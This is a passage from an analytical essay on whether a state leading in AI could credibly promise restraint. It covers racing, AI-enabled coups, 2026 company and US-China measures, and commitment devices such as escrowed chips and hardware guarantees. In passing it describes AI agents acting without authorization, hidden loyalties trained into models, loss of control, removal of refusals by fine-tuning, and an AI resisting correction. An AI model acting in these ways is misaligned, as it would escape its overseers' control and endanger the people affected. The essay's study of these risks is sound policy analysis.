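| 2 | 20% | 49% |
| 3 | 47% | 61% |
| 5 | 68% | 73% |

Aschenbrenner could point out that a leader with a gap of 0.9 or more is perfectly safe in this model. But such a leader uses its advantage for safety because the model includes no other use for it. A real government with a two-year lead might prefer to extend the lead, especially if it hoped to make the lead permanent.

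The model also assumes that a team can always reach full safety by giving up enough performance. Katzke and Futerman doubt this for a system that improves very quickly, since its developers may not know how to make it safe at any speed.

They also point to the danger of preventive attack. A rival might tolerate the leader's project if it thought it could still win, but it would think so only in a close race, which leaves no margin for safety. A two-year lead would provide that margin but would also show the rival that it was losing. Aschenbrenner similarly thinks states will have a big incentive to disable one another's data centres before one of them gains a permanent lead.

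He objects that a treaty would be too easy to cheat on. In the 1980s the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, he argues, a country that broke a treaty with a crash programme could outmatch everyone else. Katzke and Futerman reply that such a programme would need huge data centres, which other countries could see, and that a state that understood the danger would not want to cheat. They admit that cheating would be harder to detect if smaller or scattered data centres were enough.

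If China trails the United States by four to seven months, as rough comparisons of models suggest, one six-month delay would use up most or all of the American lead. Aschenbrenner's plan would then need a larger lead than the United States has, and the measures that widen it, such as secrecy and chip controls, also make rivals more suspicious.

### Limits on building AI and limits on using power

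The danger of losing control is a reason to limit how a state builds AI. The state might agree to test each model before training a stronger one, cap the computing power it uses, let inspectors into its laboratories, or slow down when a test goes badly. Ikenberry's bargain instead requires promises about how the leader uses its power.

A state could keep every promise to develop AI safely while breaking every promise to limit how it uses AI against other states. Suppose the leader developed superintelligence slowly, with excellent safeguards, and kept full control of it. It could then use the AI to dictate trade terms to its neighbours, and fear of losing control would give it no reason to stop. Its care in building the system would also make it better at dictating those terms.

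A leader that kept improving its AI after its first success would take a new risk of losing control with each version. If each version carried a 1% chance of loss of control, the chance of losing control of at least one of thirty versions would be about 26%. A permanent leader would therefore have a continuing reason to limit its own development, but it would not have to promise anyone to do so. It could write the limits into its own regulations and change them when it liked.

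The leading state would also want to stop other states from building dangerous AI, because a system that escaped from a laboratory abroad could harm it. Weaker states might accept inspection more readily if the leader accepted it too, which would give the leader a motive for common rules that it would not have if the danger stayed inside each country. But a leader with a decisive advantage could also forbid the others to build superintelligence and destroy their data centres if they tried. Whether it chose common rules would again depend on how hard the ban was to enforce.

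Limits on building AI can restrain power indirectly if they apply before anyone has secured a permanent lead. In that case, fear of losing control can keep a lead from becoming permanent, as fear of attack can.

### When insiders seize the advantage

An AI that obeys its commanders perfectly is also dangerous. Katzke and Futerman observe that if it could defeat every foreign army, the few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. These people might be officials, soldiers or company managers.

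*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI could free coup plotters from depending on soldiers or officials who might refuse. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone with access to the training process could give a system a hidden loyalty that later versions inherit. Or a handful of people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

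A race makes it harder to prevent any of these. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, warns that a crash programme would be fast and secret, so the public might learn what it meant only after the new power structure was in place. Even if its original controllers were benevolent, one corrupt official or a sophisticated hack could put their system in the wrong hands.

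Citizens and officials who would not control the AI themselves therefore have a selfish reason to bind their own government. Suppose a citizen gets 100 units of benefit if her country builds superintelligence and its government stays accountable, and 20 if a small group seizes the system. If she sees a 10% chance of a seizure without safeguards, her expected benefit is 92. Now suppose that requiring several independent bodies to approve any major use of the system would cut that chance to 2%, but the delays would reduce her benefit under an accountable government from 100 to 96. Her expected benefit would then be about 94.5, so she would be better off with the safeguards.

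Someone who expected to be in the small group, and to get 500 units from a seizure, would have reason to oppose the safeguards, since he could expect 140 units without them and about 104 with them. The rules would be easiest to pass while few people knew whether they would be in that group, as Buchanan and Tullock argued about constitutions. Most legislators, judges and generals could expect to be outside it, and they have some power to insist on safeguards before the system is finished.

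A permanent lead strengthens this reason to accept rules, because if a group seized the state, no rival could defeat it or safely shelter its opponents. If the chance of a seizure were 0.5% each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 39%.

But the safeguards that protect citizens do not necessarily protect foreigners. A legislature could forbid the government to use military AI against its own people but leave it free to use it abroad. Weaker states would be somewhat safer if no single person could command the system, because more people would have to agree to an attack. How much safer would depend on whether those people objected to dominating foreigners.

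Safeguards against insiders can also conflict with safeguards against the AI. In the racing model, the safest arrangement has few teams, and a single careful project has nobody to race against. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities, because sole access makes a seizure of power possible. One project with many overseers might meet both concerns, provided the overseers were independent and understood what they were overseeing.

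In the United States, it is not clear which insiders would need overseeing. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal contrasts about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. He thinks companies with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or build new weapons to "seize power". He also describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while the military was still using its model. A company can therefore refuse some uses of its AI, but the government can punish it for refusing, and Segal concludes that the balance between them is not settled.

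### Restraint by companies in 2026

The danger of losing control became less theoretical in 2026, when AI agents run by several companies acted without authorization, in some cases against outside computer systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive responded that September with a proposal to slow down, citing both these incidents and AI's growing part in building its successors (Amodei, 2026). He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

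He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees so that they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and in November Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had begun work. He also called for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

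Amodei thinks extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He argues that "an extra year or two" could now greatly reduce the risk. If China is only four to seven months behind and did not slow down, a one-year American delay would put it five to eight months ahead. That helps explain why he rejects a unilateral national slowdown and wants to keep American chip controls. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

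OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September and planned to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). The pause is evidence against the simplest version of the racing argument, that nobody dares to slow down unless everyone does. But the pause was voluntary, so OpenAI can resume training whenever it chooses.

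In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that companies should set the pace of AI development. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Its position resembles that of Ikenberry's leading state, which offers rules while it is ahead. The proposal could reflect genuine concern, as Karpf grants, or a wish to lock in favourable rules, or both. Whatever the motive, outside evaluators who report their findings would make the company's promise easier to check.

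The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as a way to curb Chinese AI and maintain American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The charge was predictable, because limits on the speed of AI combined with limits on China's chips would slow both countries while keeping the United States ahead. These limits would not restrict what the United States did with its lead.

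### Restraint by governments in 2026

President Trump at first refused to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as Alberto reports. In late September he signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the heads of six technology companies. It called for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026). The accord places no limit on the government.

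At a summit in Washington the same month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and a dialogue about "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But Trump was still reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

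The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. At the meeting, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). So the presidents did discuss AI before the end of November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the promised dialogue.

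The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for him, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them. He still had other objections to rules. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

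The change in Trump's language is some evidence for Katzke and Futerman. Within about two months of rejecting a slowdown, a president who wanted above all to win was citing the technology's danger as a reason for rules with his main rival. Other motives could explain the change, such as his wish to preserve a trade truce with China. Washington was also still pursuing a lead. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

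One agreement comes closer to a limit on the use of power. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that this would not affect their competition, and that American companies needed to keep their technological lead. The agreement concerns who decides to use force but leaves each state free to decide as it likes. It would help prevent an AI from starting a war by itself, but it would do little to protect a weaker state that the leading state's commanders chose to attack, or citizens whose own commanders turned the AI on them, because a human would be involved in both cases.

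None of these measures amounts to self-binding by a state in Ikenberry's sense. Companies voluntarily accepted most of the specific obligations. The two governments agreed to warn each other about accidents, to keep talking, and to keep humans in charge of major attacks. A treaty that applied the promised guardrails to government projects as well as private ones would come closer, because it would limit what the state itself could build, but it would still leave the United States free to use whatever lead it had.

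## Whether a dominant state could make a promise others would believe

A leading state may have good reason to promise restraint while it still fears an attack or the loss of its own AI. But the promise will calm a rival only if the rival believes it, which is hard because the promise covers a time when the leader will be much stronger than it is now. Being sincere does not make the leader believable, because a state that planned to break its word would make the same promise.

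*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "soft" ways of making a promise binding from "hard" ones. A soft device, such as a fine, penalizes breaking the promise. A hard device makes breaking it impossible, as when a general burns his army's boats so that it cannot retreat. Treaties mostly rely on soft devices, which work only if somebody can impose the penalty.

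### Why breaking a promise usually hurts

A state that breaks a promise may face retaliation, its partners may leave, and other states may refuse to deal with it again. Suppose cooperation is worth 2 units a year to a state, and breaking a promise would gain it 10 units once but end the cooperation from the following year on. At a discount factor of 0.95, the cooperation it would lose is worth 38 units today, so the state keeps its promise.

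Suppose AI lets the same state make for itself nearly everything its partners supplied, so that cooperation is worth only 0.2 units a year. The loss from breaking the promise falls to 3.8 units, and the state does better by breaking it. With a decisive advantage, the state also need not fear retaliation, and weaker states may have no alternative to dealing with it. Patell and Guest add that reputation matters less to a state that will not need others' trust later. They think a bad reputation would still hurt the state, because it would have to rule as a tyrant instead of prospering as an admired leader, but they doubt that this alone would restrain it.

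During the Cold War, the United States hardly needed to promise not to attack the Soviet Union without cause. Monteiro argues in *Why US Power Does Not Deter Challenges* that nobody expected such an attack because Soviet retaliation would have been so terrible. Later enemies could not retaliate in that way, so they had reason to fear an attack even if they did what Washington asked.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue more generally that power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so. In 2018 they tested this by asking 1,028 Americans about an imaginary crisis in which China demands that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers. They varied whether China or the United States was the stronger power in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam or had gone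 on to press Vietnam for more. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less credible. They found its assurances more credible when it had kept the earlier bargain.

A strong state can therefore gain some trust by behaving well, although a regional military edge in a fictional crisis is much smaller than a decisive advantage. Good behaviour can also end when the people responsible for it leave power. Cebul and colleagues describe how Bismarck reassured Germany's neighbours after its victories over Austria and France, and how his successors lost that trust. In 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme after the United States assured him that it would not seek his overthrow. Eight years later the United States intervened militarily against him.

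### Whether open politics makes a promise credible

Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at binding themselves. He argues that a general security guarantee proposed in 1815 failed mainly because the states involved could not make binding commitments, as was most visible in Tsar Alexander I's personal and eccentric foreign policy. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, describe the United States, with its open and decentralized politics, as nearly the opposite. They also describe "co-binding", in which states lock one another into institutions that constrain them all. NATO members, for example, plan their forces together and share military commands.

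Openness gives other states evidence of what a government intends and time to respond, which helps a good deal with tariffs or troop withdrawals. Glaser objects that a powerful state cannot effectively limit its own use of force when the stakes are high enough. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. But they cite a survey experiment by Takei suggesting that the penalty for breaking a promise can make assurances credible.

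Openness is also weakest around the use of force. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often order limited strikes themselves. The law then requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorizes them. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as hostilities. Government lawyers argued that the 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense, and the Trump administration took a similar view of its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. A president can also keep a covert operation from most of Congress, perhaps indefinitely.

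Patell and Guest suggest requiring presidents to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, and banning the status that lets the Pentagon brief only a handful of legislators on its most secret weapons. The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no service members and be over within a week. A later Congress could also repeal any such law.

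So Ikenberry's claim holds as a comparison, since a rival could learn more about an open state's plans than about the Tsar's. But openness restrains a government largely because the government needs many people to carry out its plans, and some of them will object, leak or refuse. If a few people could use AI to defeat a foreign country, that restraint would weaken in a democracy too.

### How a believable promise can stop being believable

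A rival may believe that a leading state will keep a promise now but doubt that it will do so once its circumstances change. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks severe now may be trivial to a country whose economy has grown many times larger, and good behaviour under today's constraints is weak evidence of how a government would behave without them.

The type-shift problem arises when a dominant state's intentions change. Game theorists call a player's hidden preferences its "type", and most signalling models assume that a type is fixed. But governments lose elections, and people who never wanted to dominate anyone may change their minds when they find that they can.

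In the earlier example, the rival would attack if it saw more than a 25% chance that the leader would turn on it. The same threshold applies if the rival trusts the present government but fears a later one. If each new government had a 5% chance of being aggressive, the chance that at least one would be aggressive is about 23% after five changes of government and 26% after six. A rival that expected the leader's advantage to last through six changes would then have reason to attack, even if it fully trusted the current government.

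This calculation assumes that an aggressive government would dominate its rival. If the penalty for doing so were large enough to deter even an aggressive government, changes of government would not matter, unless a later government valued domination more than anyone had allowed for.

### Which costs can deter an aggressive leader

Patell and Guest, following Quek, sort costly signals by when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on its conduct. A state bears a sunk cost at once, whatever it does later, as when it mobilizes troops. It bears instalment costs later, also whatever it does, as when it maintains a foreign base. When it "ties its hands", it bears a cost later, and only if it breaks its promise. It bears a reducible cost at once but recovers it by keeping the promise.

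Their appendices model each kind as a small game. The leader is either restrained, and gains nothing by dominating its rival, or aggressive, and gains a great deal. The rival cannot tell which. The leader chooses how large a signal to send, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader acquires a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it.

Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 80 units by dominating, and any leader, aggressive or not, would lose 25 in a preventive war (these numbers are invented). A leader that avoids war and does not dominate gets zero, minus any loss from sending its signal. The rival will attack unless it sees the signal.

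| Size of the cost | Would a restrained leader pay it as a sunk cost? | Would an aggressive leader pay it as a sunk cost? | Would an aggressive leader still dominate if it paid only for doing so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 90 | No | Yes | No |
| 120 | No | No | No |

A restrained leader will sink at most 25 units, because it would rather be attacked than sink more. An aggressive leader will sink up to 105, because it expects to gain 80 by dominating later and would otherwise lose 25 in a war. An aggressive leader would therefore match any amount a restrained leader is willing to sink, so the rival learns nothing from it. Instalment costs fail in the same way.

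A penalty that applies only if the leader dominates never falls on an honest leader, so it can be as large as necessary. At 80 units or more, an aggressive leader gains nothing by dominating, and the rival no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces. The penalty reveals the leader's type only in one special case, where an aggressive leader would rather fight a war immediately than hold an advantage it could not use.

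Governments usually bind themselves by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. That embarrassment is unlikely to amount to 80 units. The penalty needed to deter a state also rises with the gain from domination, so if AI raised that gain to 800 units, a penalty of 90 would not be enough.

Reducible costs have to be just as large, but nobody has to punish the leader later. The leader has already handed over the deposit, and whoever holds it only has to keep it if the leader breaks its promise. In the model, the leader also loses the deposit if its rival attacks anyway, so it loses more when reassurance fails.

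### Chips as a forfeit

Patell and Guest propose holding such a deposit in escrow, where a third party keeps something valuable until the others have met their obligations. If the third party returned it on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait until then. They therefore suggest a deposit that the leader can use while it is in escrow, so it never has to be returned. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a jurisdiction where it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run models. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

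Under this plan, the host could damage the leader's AI without attacking the leader's territory, whereas rivals would have to attack it under mutual assured AI malfunction. But the chips would have to be worth more to the leader than dominating its rival. Chips lose value as better ones appear, while the gains from dominance may be growing. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

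A leader strong enough to dominate its rival might also recover its chips by force. If it had a 70% chance of doing so, a deposit of 90 units would deter it no more than a guaranteed loss of 27. To offset a gain of 80, the deposit would have to be about 267 units. As a partial solution, Patell and Guest propose that the host destroy the chips as soon as it sees an attack on another state, which would force the leader to strike both places at once.

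The leader could also prepare by building up computing power at home, so the host and the rival would need to know how much it had there. The host would also have to be independent enough to carry out the threat, even if the leader were its most important trading partner.

### Weapons that enforce the promise

Another way to restrain a state is to build the limit into its weapons. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons that cannot attack but would sense their surroundings and fire in response to aggression. Locks on nuclear weapons already prevent unauthorized use, but the government itself can still use the weapons.

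Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the leader's arsenal and the rival knew that the leader had not tampered with them or secretly built ordinary weapons to replace them. The shields would also have to recognize an attack correctly. The leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, or an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would therefore have an incentive to argue for an attack-detection test that it secretly knew how to cheat.

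A simpler limit would be easier to agree on, such as having a missile shut itself down when it enters a rival's airspace. The missile would only have to track its own position. But a missile that can never reach the rival cannot deter it, and a limit that lifts after an attack brings back the problem of deciding whether an attack has happened.

Purely defensive weapons can also help an aggressor. An interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles cannot be used to start a war, but a leading state that could stop every retaliatory missile would be much freer to start one with other weapons. The safest active shields for a rival would be those that also protected the rival or could not stop its nuclear forces.

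The leader could instead arrange for its own assets to fail if it attacked. In Patell and Guest's toy example, a switch would cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. They compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant formally complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The snapback was a way for other countries to punish a weaker one, whereas the leading state would have to build and maintain a system for punishing itself.

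Such a machine could also go off by mistake. If the chance of a false alarm were 2% each year, the chance of at least one over twenty years would be about one in three. A rival that learned to fake the signal could disable the leader's forces before attacking. The leader would therefore want a high standard of proof or a way to cancel the punishment, and either would make the punishment easier to escape.

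### AI that refuses to take part

If a state needed AI to dominate others, the AI itself could restrain it. Companies already write model specifications, documents that describe how they intend their systems to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding to these a respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has promised in the UN Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. Treaty-following AI, a related idea, would refuse orders that broke its country's treaties.

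Even a rule that officials could easily remove would give rivals some evidence of American intentions. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes it very hard or impossible for a state to dominate others. A rule that nobody could remove would be such a guarantee, but no one knows how to build one. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's files can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests.

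A government could also stop using an AI that refused an order. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes this limitation for any promise built into an AI's parameters, since the user can shut the system down. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has already shown that Washington dislikes being refused. A rival would want to know how the government would respond to the next refusal.

The AI would also need to judge what counted as a violation. The UN Charter allows self-defence, and the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as helping to defend another country. A government could describe an attack on a rival the same way, and an AI that accepted the description would help with the attack. Refusing to design weapons would not be enough either, because an AI that did only civilian research might discover something that people could turn into a weapon without its help.

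### Limits built into the chips

Hardware might be harder to change than software. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), propose sealing an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. This processor could prove claims about the chip and its use, such as its approximate location or the amount of computing that went into a model, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

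*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains why inspectors might not be enough. Checking what a data centre does could require looking deep into a country's AI programme, and there may be no organization that every government would trust with that access. If a hardware device enforced the rules and its design were public, each government could examine the design and rely on the device instead. The paper also proposes that the rules be updatable as AI changes, which is sensible for safety. But a leader that could change the rules alone would not be bound by them, so rivals would have to approve each update.

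In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie discuss using these devices to preserve a balance of power even if one country would otherwise pull far ahead. For instance, the chips in both countries might block the training of any model much more capable than the other side's best. Patell and Guest treat this as a separate strategy from restraint, because it stops a state from gaining a decisive advantage, while restraint is about what a state does with one. For the rival, that difference is a strength, because a state that kept its ability to retaliate would not have to trust the leader's intentions, just as the Soviet Union did not have to trust Washington's.

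The verification devices do not exist yet. Their designers estimated in 2025 that they might take several years to develop, and early versions might have to compromise on security. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues think that putting the checks on the AI chip itself is especially difficult. Stronger security could delay the chip or require changes to its supply chain, and manufacturers have commercial reasons to resist both. One expert they interviewed said that security researchers had broken every hardware security module, a device built specifically to guard secrets, that they had got hold of. Separate hardware for checking would not conflict with the chip's main job, but it would still be in the territory of the state it was checking, which could use its own advanced AI to attack it.

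### Secret data centres and successor systems

Even if the leader had built restraint into every AI system it disclosed, its rival would need to know that no others existed. Patell and Guest note that ruling out a secret system might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. The leader would have a legitimate reason to resist, because inspectors might learn how to build better AI. The rival therefore could not tell from a refusal whether the leader was hiding a system.

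The problem continues with each new model. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so a system that refused to help dominate other countries might still help build a successor that would. Patell and Guest describe a possible solution, in which each system would work on a successor only if the successor kept the same guarantee. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the guarantee on, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations.

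Developers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. An AI that resisted changes to the leader's guarantee would make the leader less dangerous to its rivals, but it would also be harder to correct, and so more dangerous to everyone, including the leader.

### When a binding device works too well

A device that could lock in respect for sovereignty could lock in other principles too. A government might use it to make its own ideology permanent, or a well-meaning one might lock in a mistake. Respecting sovereignty is not always right, since governments commit terrible crimes within their own borders. An AI that could never help violate a state's sovereignty might refuse to help stop a genocide.

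*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems that can make firm commitments could leave people without recourse when the stakes are high, and could also enable extortion and brinkmanship. Whatever makes a leader's promises believable can also make its threats believable, so a leader able to bind itself to leave its neighbours alone could also bind itself to attack unless they paid. Rivals could also misuse the leader's ability to bind itself by demanding promises that go far beyond respecting their sovereignty. Patell and Guest list this among the problems researchers still need to solve.

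States could reduce these dangers by allowing changes that all of them approved. A bad rule would last only as long as one party insisted on keeping it, although that party might be the government committing the crimes. If the leader could change the rule alone, it would be easier to correct but much less credible as a promise. A procedure can make bad rules easy to correct and good ones impossible to escape only if the parties trust somebody to judge which rules are bad.

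### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest think credible restraint is hardest when adversaries are very confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it to trample them. Restraint then looks difficult, though perhaps achievable with a great deal of policy effort and technical breakthroughs. If adversaries have realistic doubts, Patell and Guest think restraint could be particularly effective, because the United States would only have to keep them below the point at which they would attack.

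They propose combining many weak measures, and the earlier example shows why this might work. A rival that took a decisive advantage seriously would hold off once it put the chance of trampling below about 31%. If its estimate starts at 50% and each measure cuts it by a fifth, the estimate falls to 40%, then 32%, then about 26%, so three measures are enough.

However, the measures may fail together. A leader strong enough to ignore Congress might also be able to seize the deposit and remove the limits from the AI, so the third safeguard might add much less than the first. Weak measures are more convincing to a rival that fears a change of government or a reckless official than to one that expects the whole American state to turn against it.

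Reassurance can backfire by alarming a rival that was not worried. The most doubtful rival in the earlier table expected to lose 15 units by holding off and 25 by going to war, so it would hold off. If an announcement about locks on AI weapons made it 90% sure that a decisive advantage was possible and 90% sure that the United States was on course for one, it would expect to lose 28 units by holding off, more than by going to war, even if the chance of trampling fell from 50% to 35%. Patell and Guest recognize this risk but think such measures would be only weak evidence of an approaching decisive advantage. General measures that would make sense without any breakthrough in AI, such as reform of war powers, could reduce the risk further.

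### Whether the promise has to come first

Nearly all these devices have to be in place before the leader's advantage is complete. The leader will admit inspectors and hand over deposits while it needs something in return, such as safety from attack. Once its rival can no longer hurt it, the leader has less reason to agree and can more easily recover a deposit or replace a restricted weapon. A rival that waited for better terms would have no way to insist on them.

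Timing is a problem, because hardware guarantees may take years to develop and the leading AI companies are only months apart. A leader that wanted to bind itself would have to begin with what is already possible, such as legislation, formal pledges and chips placed abroad, and slow down its most advanced projects until stronger devices were ready. Mazarr, who proposed formal pledges not to attack AI projects, also advises the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that it does not appear to want to subjugate others. Such conduct is better evidence than a speech, but the power-shift problem limits how much others can conclude from it before the lead is complete.

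The leader's conduct after that point would be more informative. Suppose weaker states think the leader is equally likely to be aggressive or restrained, and that an aggressive leader would have a 20% chance of turning on them in any year. After ten peaceful years, they should be about 90% confident that it is restrained. They might then spend less on precautions and cooperate more willingly, which would lower the leader's enforcement costs. But they would have learned only about the governments of those ten years, and the next one could change course.

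A leader that wanted more trust than this could still make itself vulnerable by sharing its AI and letting other states rebuild forces that it could not destroy. Those states could then hurt it if it broke its promise, so they would have good reason to believe it. But the leader would have to give up its permanent lead, and by then no other state could force it to.
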